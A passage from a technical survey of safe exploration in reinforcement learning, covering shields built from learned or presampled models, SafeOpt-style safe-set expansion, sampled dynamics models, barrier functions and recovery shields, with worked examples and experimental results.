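Before the first update, the robust shields mostly used the fallback rule, since every action looked unsafe. The first update changed the shield so much that the agent in effect faced a new environment, and its reward dropped for a while in three of the five tasks. After one or two updates, the shields mostly used the 5% threshold, except in the aircraft task, where the other plane's random movements took longer to learn, and in some cases with Hoeffding intervals, which never became narrow enough.

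Brorholt and colleagues also tested random exploration limited to actions the shield allowed. The agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had certified one acceptable route. This did not significantly affect the reward in some environments, because the first route was good enough, but in the ant and gravity tasks the agent missed better routes.

A robust shield doesn't always lead to a safer policy. In the aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent finds a mediocre route early and follows it often, so the intervals along that route narrow and it looks safer than unexplored routes. The shield then restricts the agent to that route, even if a safer one exists. An optimistic shield allows the alternatives until the data indicate that they are unsafe.

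Updating the shield more often did not always help, and no single schedule was best in every environment. The ant's average reward was −10.74 with an update every 250 episodes, compared with 5.27 with an update every 1,000. In the gravity well, the more frequent updates produced a final policy with no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32.

The distance the shield looks ahead mattered most on the two roads, as the table shows.

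| Look-ahead (steps) | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a look-ahead of 75 steps or less, the agent took the risky road and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same as with no shield. With 100 steps, the length of the road, it took the safe road and had no unsafe episodes. Results at the shorter settings gave no sign that a longer look-ahead would work. An operator who doesn't know how long a danger can take to appear could easily choose 75 and conclude from the first few dozen steps of each run that the agent is safe.

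All these experiments reset the agent after each episode, so the results say little about a machine that can only fail once.

### Shields computed from samples collected beforehand

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect all the data for the shield's model before the agent starts, so the model doesn't depend on the agent's exploration. They sample every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times, compute an interval for each transition probability, and build a robust shield that doesn't change afterwards.

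Their intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the counts and is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when an outcome is rare. On the walkway, 400 tries with four slips are enough to bound the slip rate below 5%, compared with 3,095 tries under Hoeffding's inequality at the same error probability. The bound of about 0.05% per step takes some 19,300 tries without a slip, instead of the 19 million required under Hoeffding's inequality.

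Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows keeps the risk of a violation over the whole run within the operator's limit. In their experiments, the intervals are all correct with 95% confidence. They also prove that the shield allows every policy that would be safe under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can be both safe and fully permissive when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, because their proof covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. This shield also receives information about the agent's risk budget, which starts equal to the limit. With each action, the agent must declare how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, under the worst probabilities in the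 intervals, must not exceed its current budget.

In the coin-toss example, where the limit is 0.5, an agent that takes the risk only in the left room declares a budget of 1 there and 0 in the right room, which averages 0.5. An agent that takes it only in the right room declares the reverse. The shield can allow either policy, but taking the risk in both rooms would require an average budget of 1, which is over the limit.

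Samples alone can't rule out a rare transition, so the operator has to know either the transition graph or a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Roderick and colleagues' agent uses such a lower bound.

The experiments used a media-streaming system, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man, each in two variants. With too few samples, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, and the agent couldn't start. With more samples, the reward approached that of a shield built from the true model. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities instead of intervals often earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit when samples were scarce.

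The robust shields stayed within the limit in every test, but the proof is much better evidence than the tests. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18%.

The samples came from a simulator in which every action was taken in every state, including the fatal ones, so collecting them put no real machine at risk. The simulator needs to reproduce only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. But the guarantee applies to the simulator's probabilities, so it holds for the real machine only if the two agree. If the samples come from earlier runs of the machine instead, any accidents in them really happened, and recorded runs rarely cover every action in every state.

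The method of Brorholt and colleagues puts the real machine at risk while the agent trains, with no guarantee against accidents. However, it mainly needs data about the actions the agent uses, which is far less than sampling everything would require. Both methods need a finite list of states. For machines that move continuously, such as drones and robot arms, researchers usually learn the laws of motion with a Gaussian process instead, and use a backup controller to recover when the agent gets too close to danger.

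## Growing a set of states known to be safe

An agent that learns its own shield has to try an action, often many times, to find out how risky it is. Safe-set methods can sometimes avoid this. If safety changes gradually from one state to the next, the agent can use measurements from states already certified as safe to certify their neighbours.

### SafeOpt

Many of these methods build on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and tested on movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt has no states to move between. It picks a setting, such as the gains of a robot's controller, tries it, and gets a noisy measurement of how well it worked. In the original version, a setting is safe if its performance stays above a threshold. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization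 with Safety Constraints*, allow separate safety scores, each with its own limit. With one safety score g and a threshold h, their algorithm works like this:

1. It starts from a safe seed of at least one setting.
2. For every setting a, it computes an interval that should contain the true safety score, from a lower bound l(a) to an upper bound u(a). It does the same for performance.
3. It certifies a new setting a′ if some certified setting a satisfies l(a) − L · distance(a, a′) ≥ h, where L is the Lipschitz constant.
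4. It marks the expanders. These are certified settings where a good measurement could certify something new, so that u(a) − L · distance(a, a′) ≥ h for some uncertified a′.
5. It marks the potential optimizers, which are certified settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound among all certified settings.
6. It tries whichever marked setting has the widest interval, then returns to step 2 with the new measurement.

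Early on, the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so the algorithm mostly expands it. Later, the algorithm alternates between expanding the set and comparing the best candidates. Whenever the operator stops the algorithm, it recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance.

The intervals come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives the uncertainty at each point. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. Suppose that before any measurements, the model gives each score a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement reduces the score's standard deviation to about 0.1 at the measured setting, 0.45 at a setting whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with the score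 at the measured setting, and 0.87 where the correlation is 0.5.

Each interval extends some number of these standard deviations to either side of the prediction. The safety proof of Berkenkamp and colleagues sets this number to

B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where σ is the noise level, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and γ is the most information that the measurements taken so far could have provided about the function. B is the RKHS norm bound, an assumed limit on how irregular the function is. If B is correct, which is hard to check, all the intervals contain the true values for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

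### Five cells in a row

Suppose five cells, such as positions of a dial or squares on a map, lie in a row. The threshold is 0, and the safety score changes by at most 0.1 from one cell to the next. At first, only cell 1 is known to be safe.

| Cell | True score | Certified by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Safe seed |
| 2 | 0.20 | Cell 1: 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.14 | Cell 1: 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 |
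| 4 | 0.05 | Cell 3: 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 | Nothing |

Measurements at cell 1 give a lower bound of 0.25, which certifies cells 2 and 3. It doesn't certify cell 4, because 0.25 − 0.3 is below 0. Measurements at cell 3 then give a lower bound of 0.12, which certifies cell 4.

Cell 5 is safer than cell 4, but the algorithm can never certify it. Certifying it from cell 4 would take a lower bound of 0.1 at cell 4, where the true score is only 0.05. The other cells can't certify it either. Cell 3, for example, is two steps away and would need a score of 0.2, but it can have at most 0.15 because cell 4 has a score of 0.05. More measurements only bring the lower bound at cell 4 closer to 0.05. Once the upper bound there falls below 0.1, cell 4 no longer counts as an expander and the algorithm stops trying to certify cell 5. A smaller Lipschitz constant would be wrong, since the score rises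 by 0.1 between cells 4 and 5.

The proof that the algorithm finds a good setting therefore covers only the safely reachable set. This set starts as the safe seed and grows by repeatedly adding every setting that could be certified if all scores in the set were known to within ε, until there is nothing left to add. In the example, the safely reachable set consists of cells 1 to 4 if ε is 0.04 or less. If ε is 0.05, the set stops at cell 3, because the algorithm may then be able to guarantee only that cell 3's score is at least 0.09.

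Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after enough experiments, the recommended setting performs within ε of the best one in this set. The bound on the number of experiments grows with the size of the set and at least quadruples when ε is halved. If cell 5 has by far the best performance, the algorithm recommends a much worse setting and still satisfies the theorem. SafeOpt therefore doesn't have to assume that the safe region contains enough informative data to find the best safe setting, because the theorem leaves out any setting that can't be found from that data.

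### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune a real robot, which they describe as a first. The robot, a small commercial quadrotor, had to move one metre sideways and hold its position. Its controller had two adjustable gains with 10,000 possible combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. After 30 flights of five seconds each, the algorithm had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the safety threshold. An ordinary optimizer would have started with the combination whose performance was most uncertain, which makes the quadrotor unstable.

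The initial controller was stable but slow. The threshold had to be somewhat below its performance, because a threshold equal to it would leave no margin for certifying any neighbouring controllers.

In the 2016 experiments with a more aggressive controller, the only safety requirement was at first based on performance. The performance score measured how closely the quadrotor followed its target, so it rewarded fast reactions, which also amplified sensor noise. The algorithm kept certifying faster settings until a serious crash ended the experiment. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second requirement, that the quadrotor never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. With this limit, the algorithm explored without a violation until it could expand the safe set no further. The proof covers only the safety requirements that the designer specifies, and the first version had no limit on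 rotation speed.

The quadrotor also flew in a circle, starting at 1 metre per second. The algorithm treated speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process, so it could use what it had learned at low speed to certify settings for slightly higher speeds. The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second before the tracking error hit its limit.

These experiments departed from the theory by using no Lipschitz constant and by certifying a setting if the Gaussian process's own lower bound there was above the threshold. The safety proof still holds, but the algorithm is no longer proven to explore everything it safely can. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, also do without the constant, which they describe as difficult to tune. Their algorithm replaces the expanders with a direct estimate of how much a measurement would reveal about whether an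 uncertified setting is safe. They prove that it eventually certifies the largest region that can be learned safely under their model.

The second departure was to use a fixed interval of two standard deviations on either side of the predicted mean. If the model is right, the true score lies below this interval about 2.3% of the time. In the worst case, 30 independent flights right at the edge of certification would have a 50% chance of at least one violation. The absence of violations in the 30 flights is therefore partly due to cautious choices elsewhere in the model and partly due to many flights being well inside the safe set.

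Tuning two gains is also a small search problem. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations, but six give a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues say their method is mostly suitable for problems with few parameters.

### Reaching a separate safe region

To get to cell 5, an algorithm has to try something it can't certify as safe. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible for controllers by relying on the delay that usually comes before a bad controller causes harm. SafeOpt treats each experiment as a single event with a result at the end, but on a robot, somebody can watch the experiment and switch to a different controller before anything breaks.

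GoSafe first runs SafeOpt until it can improve no further. It then starts the robot from other positions and speeds to find the states from which its known controllers can keep the robot safe. It tries uncertified controllers only after it has found this region of states, where a backup controller is available. If the robot reaches the edge of the region, a backup takes over and the algorithm records the trial as a failure. If a trial ends without an intervention, its controller becomes the seed of a new region of safe controllers, where SafeOpt can start again.

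Besides SafeOpt's assumptions, GoSafe's safety proof assumes that the algorithm can monitor the robot's state continuously. GoSafe can find the best controller overall only if that controller keeps the robot inside the region where backups are available. It misses any controller that would briefly leave that region and recover, because a backup always interrupts it. The approach is no use when harm is immediate or irreversible, as with a dose of medicine.

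Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced at the end of a rotating arm. GoSafe spent 20 experiments on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning where the backups worked. During the global search that followed, the backup took over in most trials, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, and the pole didn't fall in any run. A standard optimizer that tolerates failures found a similarly good controller after 28 experiments in one run and 18 in another, but the pole fell 10 and 7 times, respectively. The second region was only slightly better than the first, so the extra 100 experiments brought little improvement on this machine, though an operator doesn't know beforehand whether a better region exists.

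### Getting there and getting back

A quadrotor can use any certified gains on its next flight, but a rover can't jump from one certified square to another. It has to drive there, and it may not be able to drive back. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this situation. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, admits a state to the safe set only if it passes three tests:

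- The certification rule gives it a high enough safety score.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
- The agent can return from it to the current safe set by passing only through certified states.

The third property is returnability. To check it, a program starts with the current safe set and adds every certified state with an action that leads into the set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add.

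Suppose the example has a ledge between cells 3 and 4 that the agent can drop down but not climb. Cell 4 still has a positive score, so the agent would come to no harm there, but it could leave only through cell 5, which it can't certify. SafeMDP therefore keeps the agent out of cell 4. If a certified detour led from cell 4 back to cell 1, the agent could enter cell 4.

In each round, SafeMDP picks the expander with the widest interval and sends the agent there by the shortest path inside the safe set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that such a path always exists if safe paths connect the seed states to each other. The safe set therefore behaves like a communicating MDP, even though the environment around it may contain traps.

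With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has certified the whole safely reachable set to within ε. This set is smaller than in SafeOpt because it excludes states that the agent cannot safely reach or cannot safely leave.

In a simulation, a rover explored a real map of Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, from a flat area between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. Turchetta and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time:

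- Without the returnability test, the rover never tried to climb a steep slope, but it soon ended up in a place with no safe way out.
- Without the safety scores, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area, because it spent its measurements on places that couldn't enlarge the safe set.

A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe action. As in the quadrotor tests, the intervals had a fixed width, which is meant to limit the risk in each round rather than over the whole run.

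### Exploring only what the task needs

SafeMDP ignores rewards and maps everything it safely can. If the agent's goal is in cell 2, it doesn't need to take measurements at cell 3 to certify that cell 4 is safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, an add-on for algorithms that ignore safety, which avoids such unnecessary measurements.

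GoOSE keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even if every score is at its lower bound, and an optimistic set of states that could still be safe if the scores are near their upper bounds. The agent may visit only states in the pessimistic set. The original algorithm proposes a target from the optimistic set. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at states in the pessimistic set that could help certify the target, or a state on the way to it, as safe. It continues until it has either certified the target or ruled it out. If it rules the target out, the original algorithm proposes another.

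GoOSE also applies the certification rule repeatedly before taking another measurement. If each state in a chain of 100 certifies the next, SafeMDP needs 99 rounds to add them all, and GoOSE needs one.

In simulations on maps of 16 Martian sites, a rover had to find a safe path to a given target. GoOSE needed 30.0% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first path and travelled 12.7% as much while exploring. An older method travelled only 0.7% as much as SafeMDP, but it isn't guaranteed to find a safe path even when one exists. GoOSE has the same worst-case bound as SafeMDP because a difficult target may require exploring everything.

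Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that must also learn its rewards. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the set of states known to be safe and then maximizes reward inside it. In the second phase, it assumes each uncertain reward is at the top of its confidence interval, so the agent visits promising states until it knows their rewards. Wachi and Sui prove guarantees for both safety and the quality of the final policy, while earlier methods of this kind guaranteed only safety. An optional rule ends the first phase early, once the best policy for the task no longer leads out of the safe set.

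### A cheaper estimate

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. This is a serious limitation for a rover with a small onboard computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026) introduces CoLSafe-MDP, which keeps the two phases of SNO-MDP but replaces the Gaussian process with a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements.

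The method estimates a state's score by averaging all measurements taken within a distance λ of that state. It stores running totals for each state, so a new measurement changes only the totals of states within λ of it, and the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data collected. The method requires only a Lipschitz constant, rather than an RKHS norm bound.

The estimate can be wrong because of measurement noise, which averages out as data accumulate. It can also be wrong because the average includes other states up to λ away, whose true scores may differ by up to Lλ. More data doesn't remove this second error. In the paper's grid test, L is 0.08 and λ is 1, so the error margin never falls below 0.08.

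This affects the two theorems differently. A wide error margin doesn't weaken the first, which is the safety guarantee, though it slows the growth of the safe set. The second theorem states that exploration ends after a finite, though possibly very large, number of steps, and that the total discounted reward is then within

2β̄ / (1 − γ)

of the best that any policy can get in the safe, reachable states. β̄ is the error margin at which exploration stops, and the designer has to set it above Lλ. With the discount factor γ = 0.99 used in the tests, the permitted loss is more than 2 × 0.08/0.01 = 16. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the largest possible total is 100, so "near-optimal" can mean giving up 16% of it.

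In practice the agent did better than this. On a 20 by 20 grid with random rewards and safety scores, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP found similarly good rewards, and neither entered an unsafe state. CoLSafe-MDP needed more rounds because it expands the safe set more cautiously, but its computing time barely rose between 50 and 300 rounds.

The second test used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the area. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds to explore and 35 seconds for the second phase, compared with 10.73 and 76 seconds for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations, and SNO-MDP had one during exploration.

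The difference in speed follows from how the two estimators work and should carry over to other maps. The difference in violations is much weaker evidence. A single violation could be due to chance, and SNO-MDP used a fixed interval width that its proof doesn't cover. CoLSafe-MDP used the same Lipschitz constant on Mars as on the artificial grid, and its guarantee holds only if the real terrain is at least that smooth.

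SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP all assume deterministic transitions, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP also require the agent to know in advance where each action leads. Turchetta and colleagues meet this requirement for the rover by treating Mars as flat when they describe the moves, so driving north always leads to the next square north. They then use the safety score to rule out moves up slopes that are too steep, so the agent has to learn only which moves are safe. But if a wheel slips on a permitted slope, the rover may end up in an uncertified square, and the proof no longer applies.

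## Exploring safely when the laws of motion are uncertain

A slipping wheel breaks the proof behind SafeMDP because the agent must know exactly where each move ends. Few machines are that predictable. Engineers often describe the motion of a robot, car or drone as

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t,

where x_t is the state (positions, angles and speeds), a_t is the action, w_t is random noise, and the function f is the system's dynamics. An operator may know f roughly from physics or a simulator, but not how well the tyres grip this particular floor or how late the motors respond.

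### Safe under every plausible model

Safe model-based reinforcement learning deals with this by learning a model of f and estimating the model's error. After n episodes, the model predicts the next state as μ_n(x, a), with an uncertainty σ_n(x, a) that is small near past data and larger elsewhere. If the model's assumptions hold, the true f lies within β_n σ_n of the prediction for all states and actions with high probability. The factor β_n sets the width of this band, and every function inside the band is a plausible model.

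The agent may use only policies that are safe under all plausible models, since any of them could be the true one. Suppose the data so far are consistent with a car needing anything from 2 to 6 metres to stop. Braking 7 metres before a wall is safe under every plausible model, but braking at 4 metres isn't. A few stops from 7 metres might narrow the range to between 2.8 and 3.2 metres, after which the agent may also brake at 4 metres.

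The agent has to choose informative policies from among the permitted ones. If it always drives slowly, the model's predictions about braking at high speed stay uncertain, and the agent never gets permission to drive faster.

Most methods of this kind use the limit on expected cost from constrained MDPs. The safety check is then

max J_c(π, f̃) ≤ d,

where J_c is the expected total cost of an episode and the maximum runs over all plausible models f̃. There are infinitely many of these, and finding the worst one is generally intractable.

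### A finite sample of models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the infinite set with M random samples. Their algorithm, SBSRL, works like this:

1. It draws M complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts.
2. Before each episode, it clips these functions to the current band, so that they fit the data collected so far.
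3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions. The policy's expected cost must be at most d − Δ_ζ under every one of the M functions, and its predicted path must pass through enough uncertainty.
4. It runs this policy for an episode, updates the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.
5. Once no policy meets both conditions, it drops the one about uncertainty and returns the best policy that meets the other.

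The safety proof needs only one of the M functions to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics. A policy that meets the limit under all M functions also meets it under that one, and the margin Δ_ζ covers the difference between that function and the true dynamics.

The number of samples depends on how likely a single one is to be close enough. With d_x state dimensions and an RKHS norm bound of B, this probability is at least

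p = exp(−d_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) depends on the kernel and grows as ζ shrinks. The chance that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)^M. To keep it below δ, the algorithm needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

With B = 1, φ(ζ) = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 35 samples for one state dimension, 444 for two, about 66,000 for four and about 120 million for seven.

The margin is

Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x T² C_max / σ_w,

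where T is the number of steps per episode, C_max is the highest possible cost per step and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. T appears squared because a model error can affect any of the T steps, and each error can change the cost of the whole remaining episode. Less noise means a larger margin, since noise makes the predictions of two similar models overlap.

With 100 steps, four state dimensions, costs of up to 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 ζ. To keep it below 5, one sample has to match the true dynamics to within 0.000025 everywhere, so M may have to be far larger than in the previous example. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, but found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

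### Exploration as a constraint

Earlier methods often encourage exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward. The designer has to tune this bonus, because the agent spends its time in irrelevant places if the bonus is too large and explores too little if it is too small.

SBSRL instead sets a minimum for the total uncertainty that the agent expects to meet along its path:

d_σ = ε σ_w / (2 G T β_n),

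where ε is the permitted loss of reward in the final policy and G is the highest possible reward or cost per step, whichever is larger. The constraint has no effect when the policy with the highest predicted reward is already informative enough.

This constraint also replaces the usual assumption of sufficient exploration with a test the algorithm can run. If no safe policy reaches the minimum, the model is accurate along the path of every policy it certifies as safe. Each of these policies then has a predicted reward within ε/2 of its true reward, so the one with the highest predicted reward is at most ε worse than the best of them. The agent doesn't have to visit every state, and it never needs data from states that only unsafe policies reach.

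The proof relies on five assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and always equally strong. A weaker version allows other noise with light tails, but the amount of data needed then grows exponentially with the length of the episode.
- The operator has a first guess of the dynamics and knows an RKHS norm bound on its error.
- At least one policy stays below the cost limit by some margin under all dynamics that this prior knowledge allows.
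- The first guess and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous.
- The information gain, which is the most that a given number of measurements can reveal about the dynamics, grows slowly. Its cube has to grow more slowly than the number of measurements. Common smooth kernels meet this condition if the designer first maps the states and actions into a bounded range.

The first three are enough for safety, meaning that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit. The cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit. With all five, exploration ends after a finite number of episodes, and halving ε requires at least four times as many episodes.

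The final policy is near-optimal only among policies that the agent can reach from its initial safe ones by gradual changes, without coming too close to the cost limit on the way. SafeOpt's guarantee has a similar restriction.

### From 30 sampled functions to five neural networks

Vignola and colleagues first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum with a limit on its rotation speed, and swinging up a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's distance from the centre. With only 30 samples (M = 30), the agent stayed within the limits throughout learning and ended up close to the best possible reward. When they ignored the model's uncertainty and applied the constraint only to its average prediction, the agent exceeded the limit in both tasks.

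However, these experiments don't follow the theorem exactly. The computing budget determined the number of samples, rather than the formula, and the solver treated the constraints as penalties. In the main experiments, the algorithm also sampled each transition separately instead of keeping M fixed functions, which the theory doesn't cover. A version with fixed functions had no violations either. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, slightly exceeded the limit on the cart.

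Gaussian processes (GPs) become too slow for larger tasks, so Vignola and colleagues also built a version that uses five neural networks trained on the same data. The spread of the networks' predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate, but there is no guarantee that any of the five is close to the true dynamics. They call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems".

They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to get around an obstacle made of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres, so a policy could count as safe without avoiding every collision. The networks first learned from 25,000 real transitions collected with a safe but mediocre policy. Over 75 further episodes, repeated three times, the agent improved on that policy and kept its cost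 within the limit. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs.

The neural version also stayed within the cost limit in five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. These results are good evidence that the approach works when the initial data are adequate, but they are not evidence for the probability in the theorem.

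### Exploring first, or while doing the task

ActSafe, an algorithm from 2025, explores in a separate phase before it tries to earn reward. In that phase, the agent ignores the reward and chooses safe policies only for the information they provide. ActSafe's starting assumptions are similar to SBSRL's and include an initial model with reliable uncertainty estimates and policies that are safe under that model. Vignola and colleagues point out that the practical version replaces the worst-case safety check with a heuristic, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

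ActSafe's performance guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may collect very little reward in the first phase, when it only explores. Vignola and colleagues ran ActSafe on the pendulum with three and with five episodes of pure exploration, and SBSRL reached good performance sooner than ActSafe did in either case. Losing a few episodes this way matters little in a pendulum simulation, but it could be expensive on a production line.

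*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that lets the agent explore while it works on its task. SOOPER needs a cautious policy to fall back on, which can come from a simulator or old data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

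Suppose the limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, and later costs count in full. It may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but not one with an estimate of 5.

SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost of each step, which avoids a search for the worst plausible model. The proof can require a very large multiple. With four state dimensions, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1, β = 2 and the other constants equal to 1, the multiple is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 6 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

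The agent trains inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected cost stays within the limit with high probability, and that regret over N episodes grows roughly as Γ^{7/2}√N, where Γ is the information gain. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, this regret bound covers the reward lost during learning. For kernels whose information gain grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode goes to zero.

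The proof assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and an RKHS norm bound. It also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's. This last condition is hard to meet because the agent may hand over control in a state that the cautious policy would never have reached on its own. For example, a driving policy that is safe only on its usual route doesn't satisfy it.

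In five simulated tasks, the cautious policies were trained with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five, and its rewards matched or beat those of the other methods that did. On a real race car, it started with a cautious policy from a physics simulator and earned about twice that policy's reward, without exceeding the limit in any of five runs. SOOPER also uses neural networks in practice, so its guarantee depends on how well the spread of their predictions reflects their true error. Vignola and colleagues later reported that SBSRL earned higher rewards than SOOPER in simulation when both started from the same data.

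### Safety filters and barrier functions

A limit on expected cost isn't enough if one bad state can destroy the machine. Control engineers use a safety filter, the counterpart of a shield, to keep the system inside a region where it can stay safe.

Many filters use a control barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. One common version allows an action only if

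b(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α) b(x_t),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and α is 0.2. At 10 metres, the robot may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step, then at most 1.6 metres, and so on, so it never hits the wall. The filter usually picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For many machines, this is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve at every step.

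The difficult part is finding a valid function. Distance alone doesn't work, because a car can have distance left and already be going too fast to stop. Instead, b could be the distance that would remain after the car brakes as hard as possible. The safe region then excludes states where the car can't stop in time, as a shield's winning region does.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis can compute the largest region in which a system can stay safe, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Designers therefore often write safety constraints by hand. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* argues that these constraints usually leave the agent a needlessly small region to explore.

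### Recovery shields

A recovery shield needs a backup controller and an invariant set, a region smaller than the whole safe region in which this controller can keep the system forever despite noise and disturbances. It doesn't need a barrier function for the whole safe region. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combine such a controller with a model of the dynamics that the agent learns as it goes.

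Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action once and the backup controller then ran for N steps. For each step, the Gaussian process gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the action only if all the ellipsoids lie inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as it can get back, much as in SafeMDP's returnability test.

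The risks of individual steps add up, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees a 90% chance of no violation over 1,000 steps. Confirming that tolerance by simulating random outcomes would take about 46,000 simulations per decision, so Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the ellipsoids with a formula.

The proof assumes that the agent starts in the invariant set, that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, that the Gaussian process's error estimates are reliable, and that the predicted states follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption and found that it mostly held, but in one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed the statistical tests. The stated probabilities are therefore only approximate in that task. The failures don't show that the shield was unsafe, because tests with 5,000 samples per step detect even small deviations.

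At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 100% in all ten simulated tasks. It violated the constraints early in training, before the model's error estimates were reliable. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this early period, when the agent has the least data, unless the operator can calibrate the model beforehand.

The shield also reduced performance in some tasks. When a cart had to keep a pole upright while moving at a target speed, the shielded agent earned an average of 30.7. An agent trained with a limit on expected cost earned 152 and was safe in 98% of cases.

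The most difficult task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state dimensions. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright and the learned policy never acted. A perfect safety score under these conditions is little evidence of safe exploration. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the limits of the backup controller and the small size of the invariant set they could verify.

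### Where safe exploration stops

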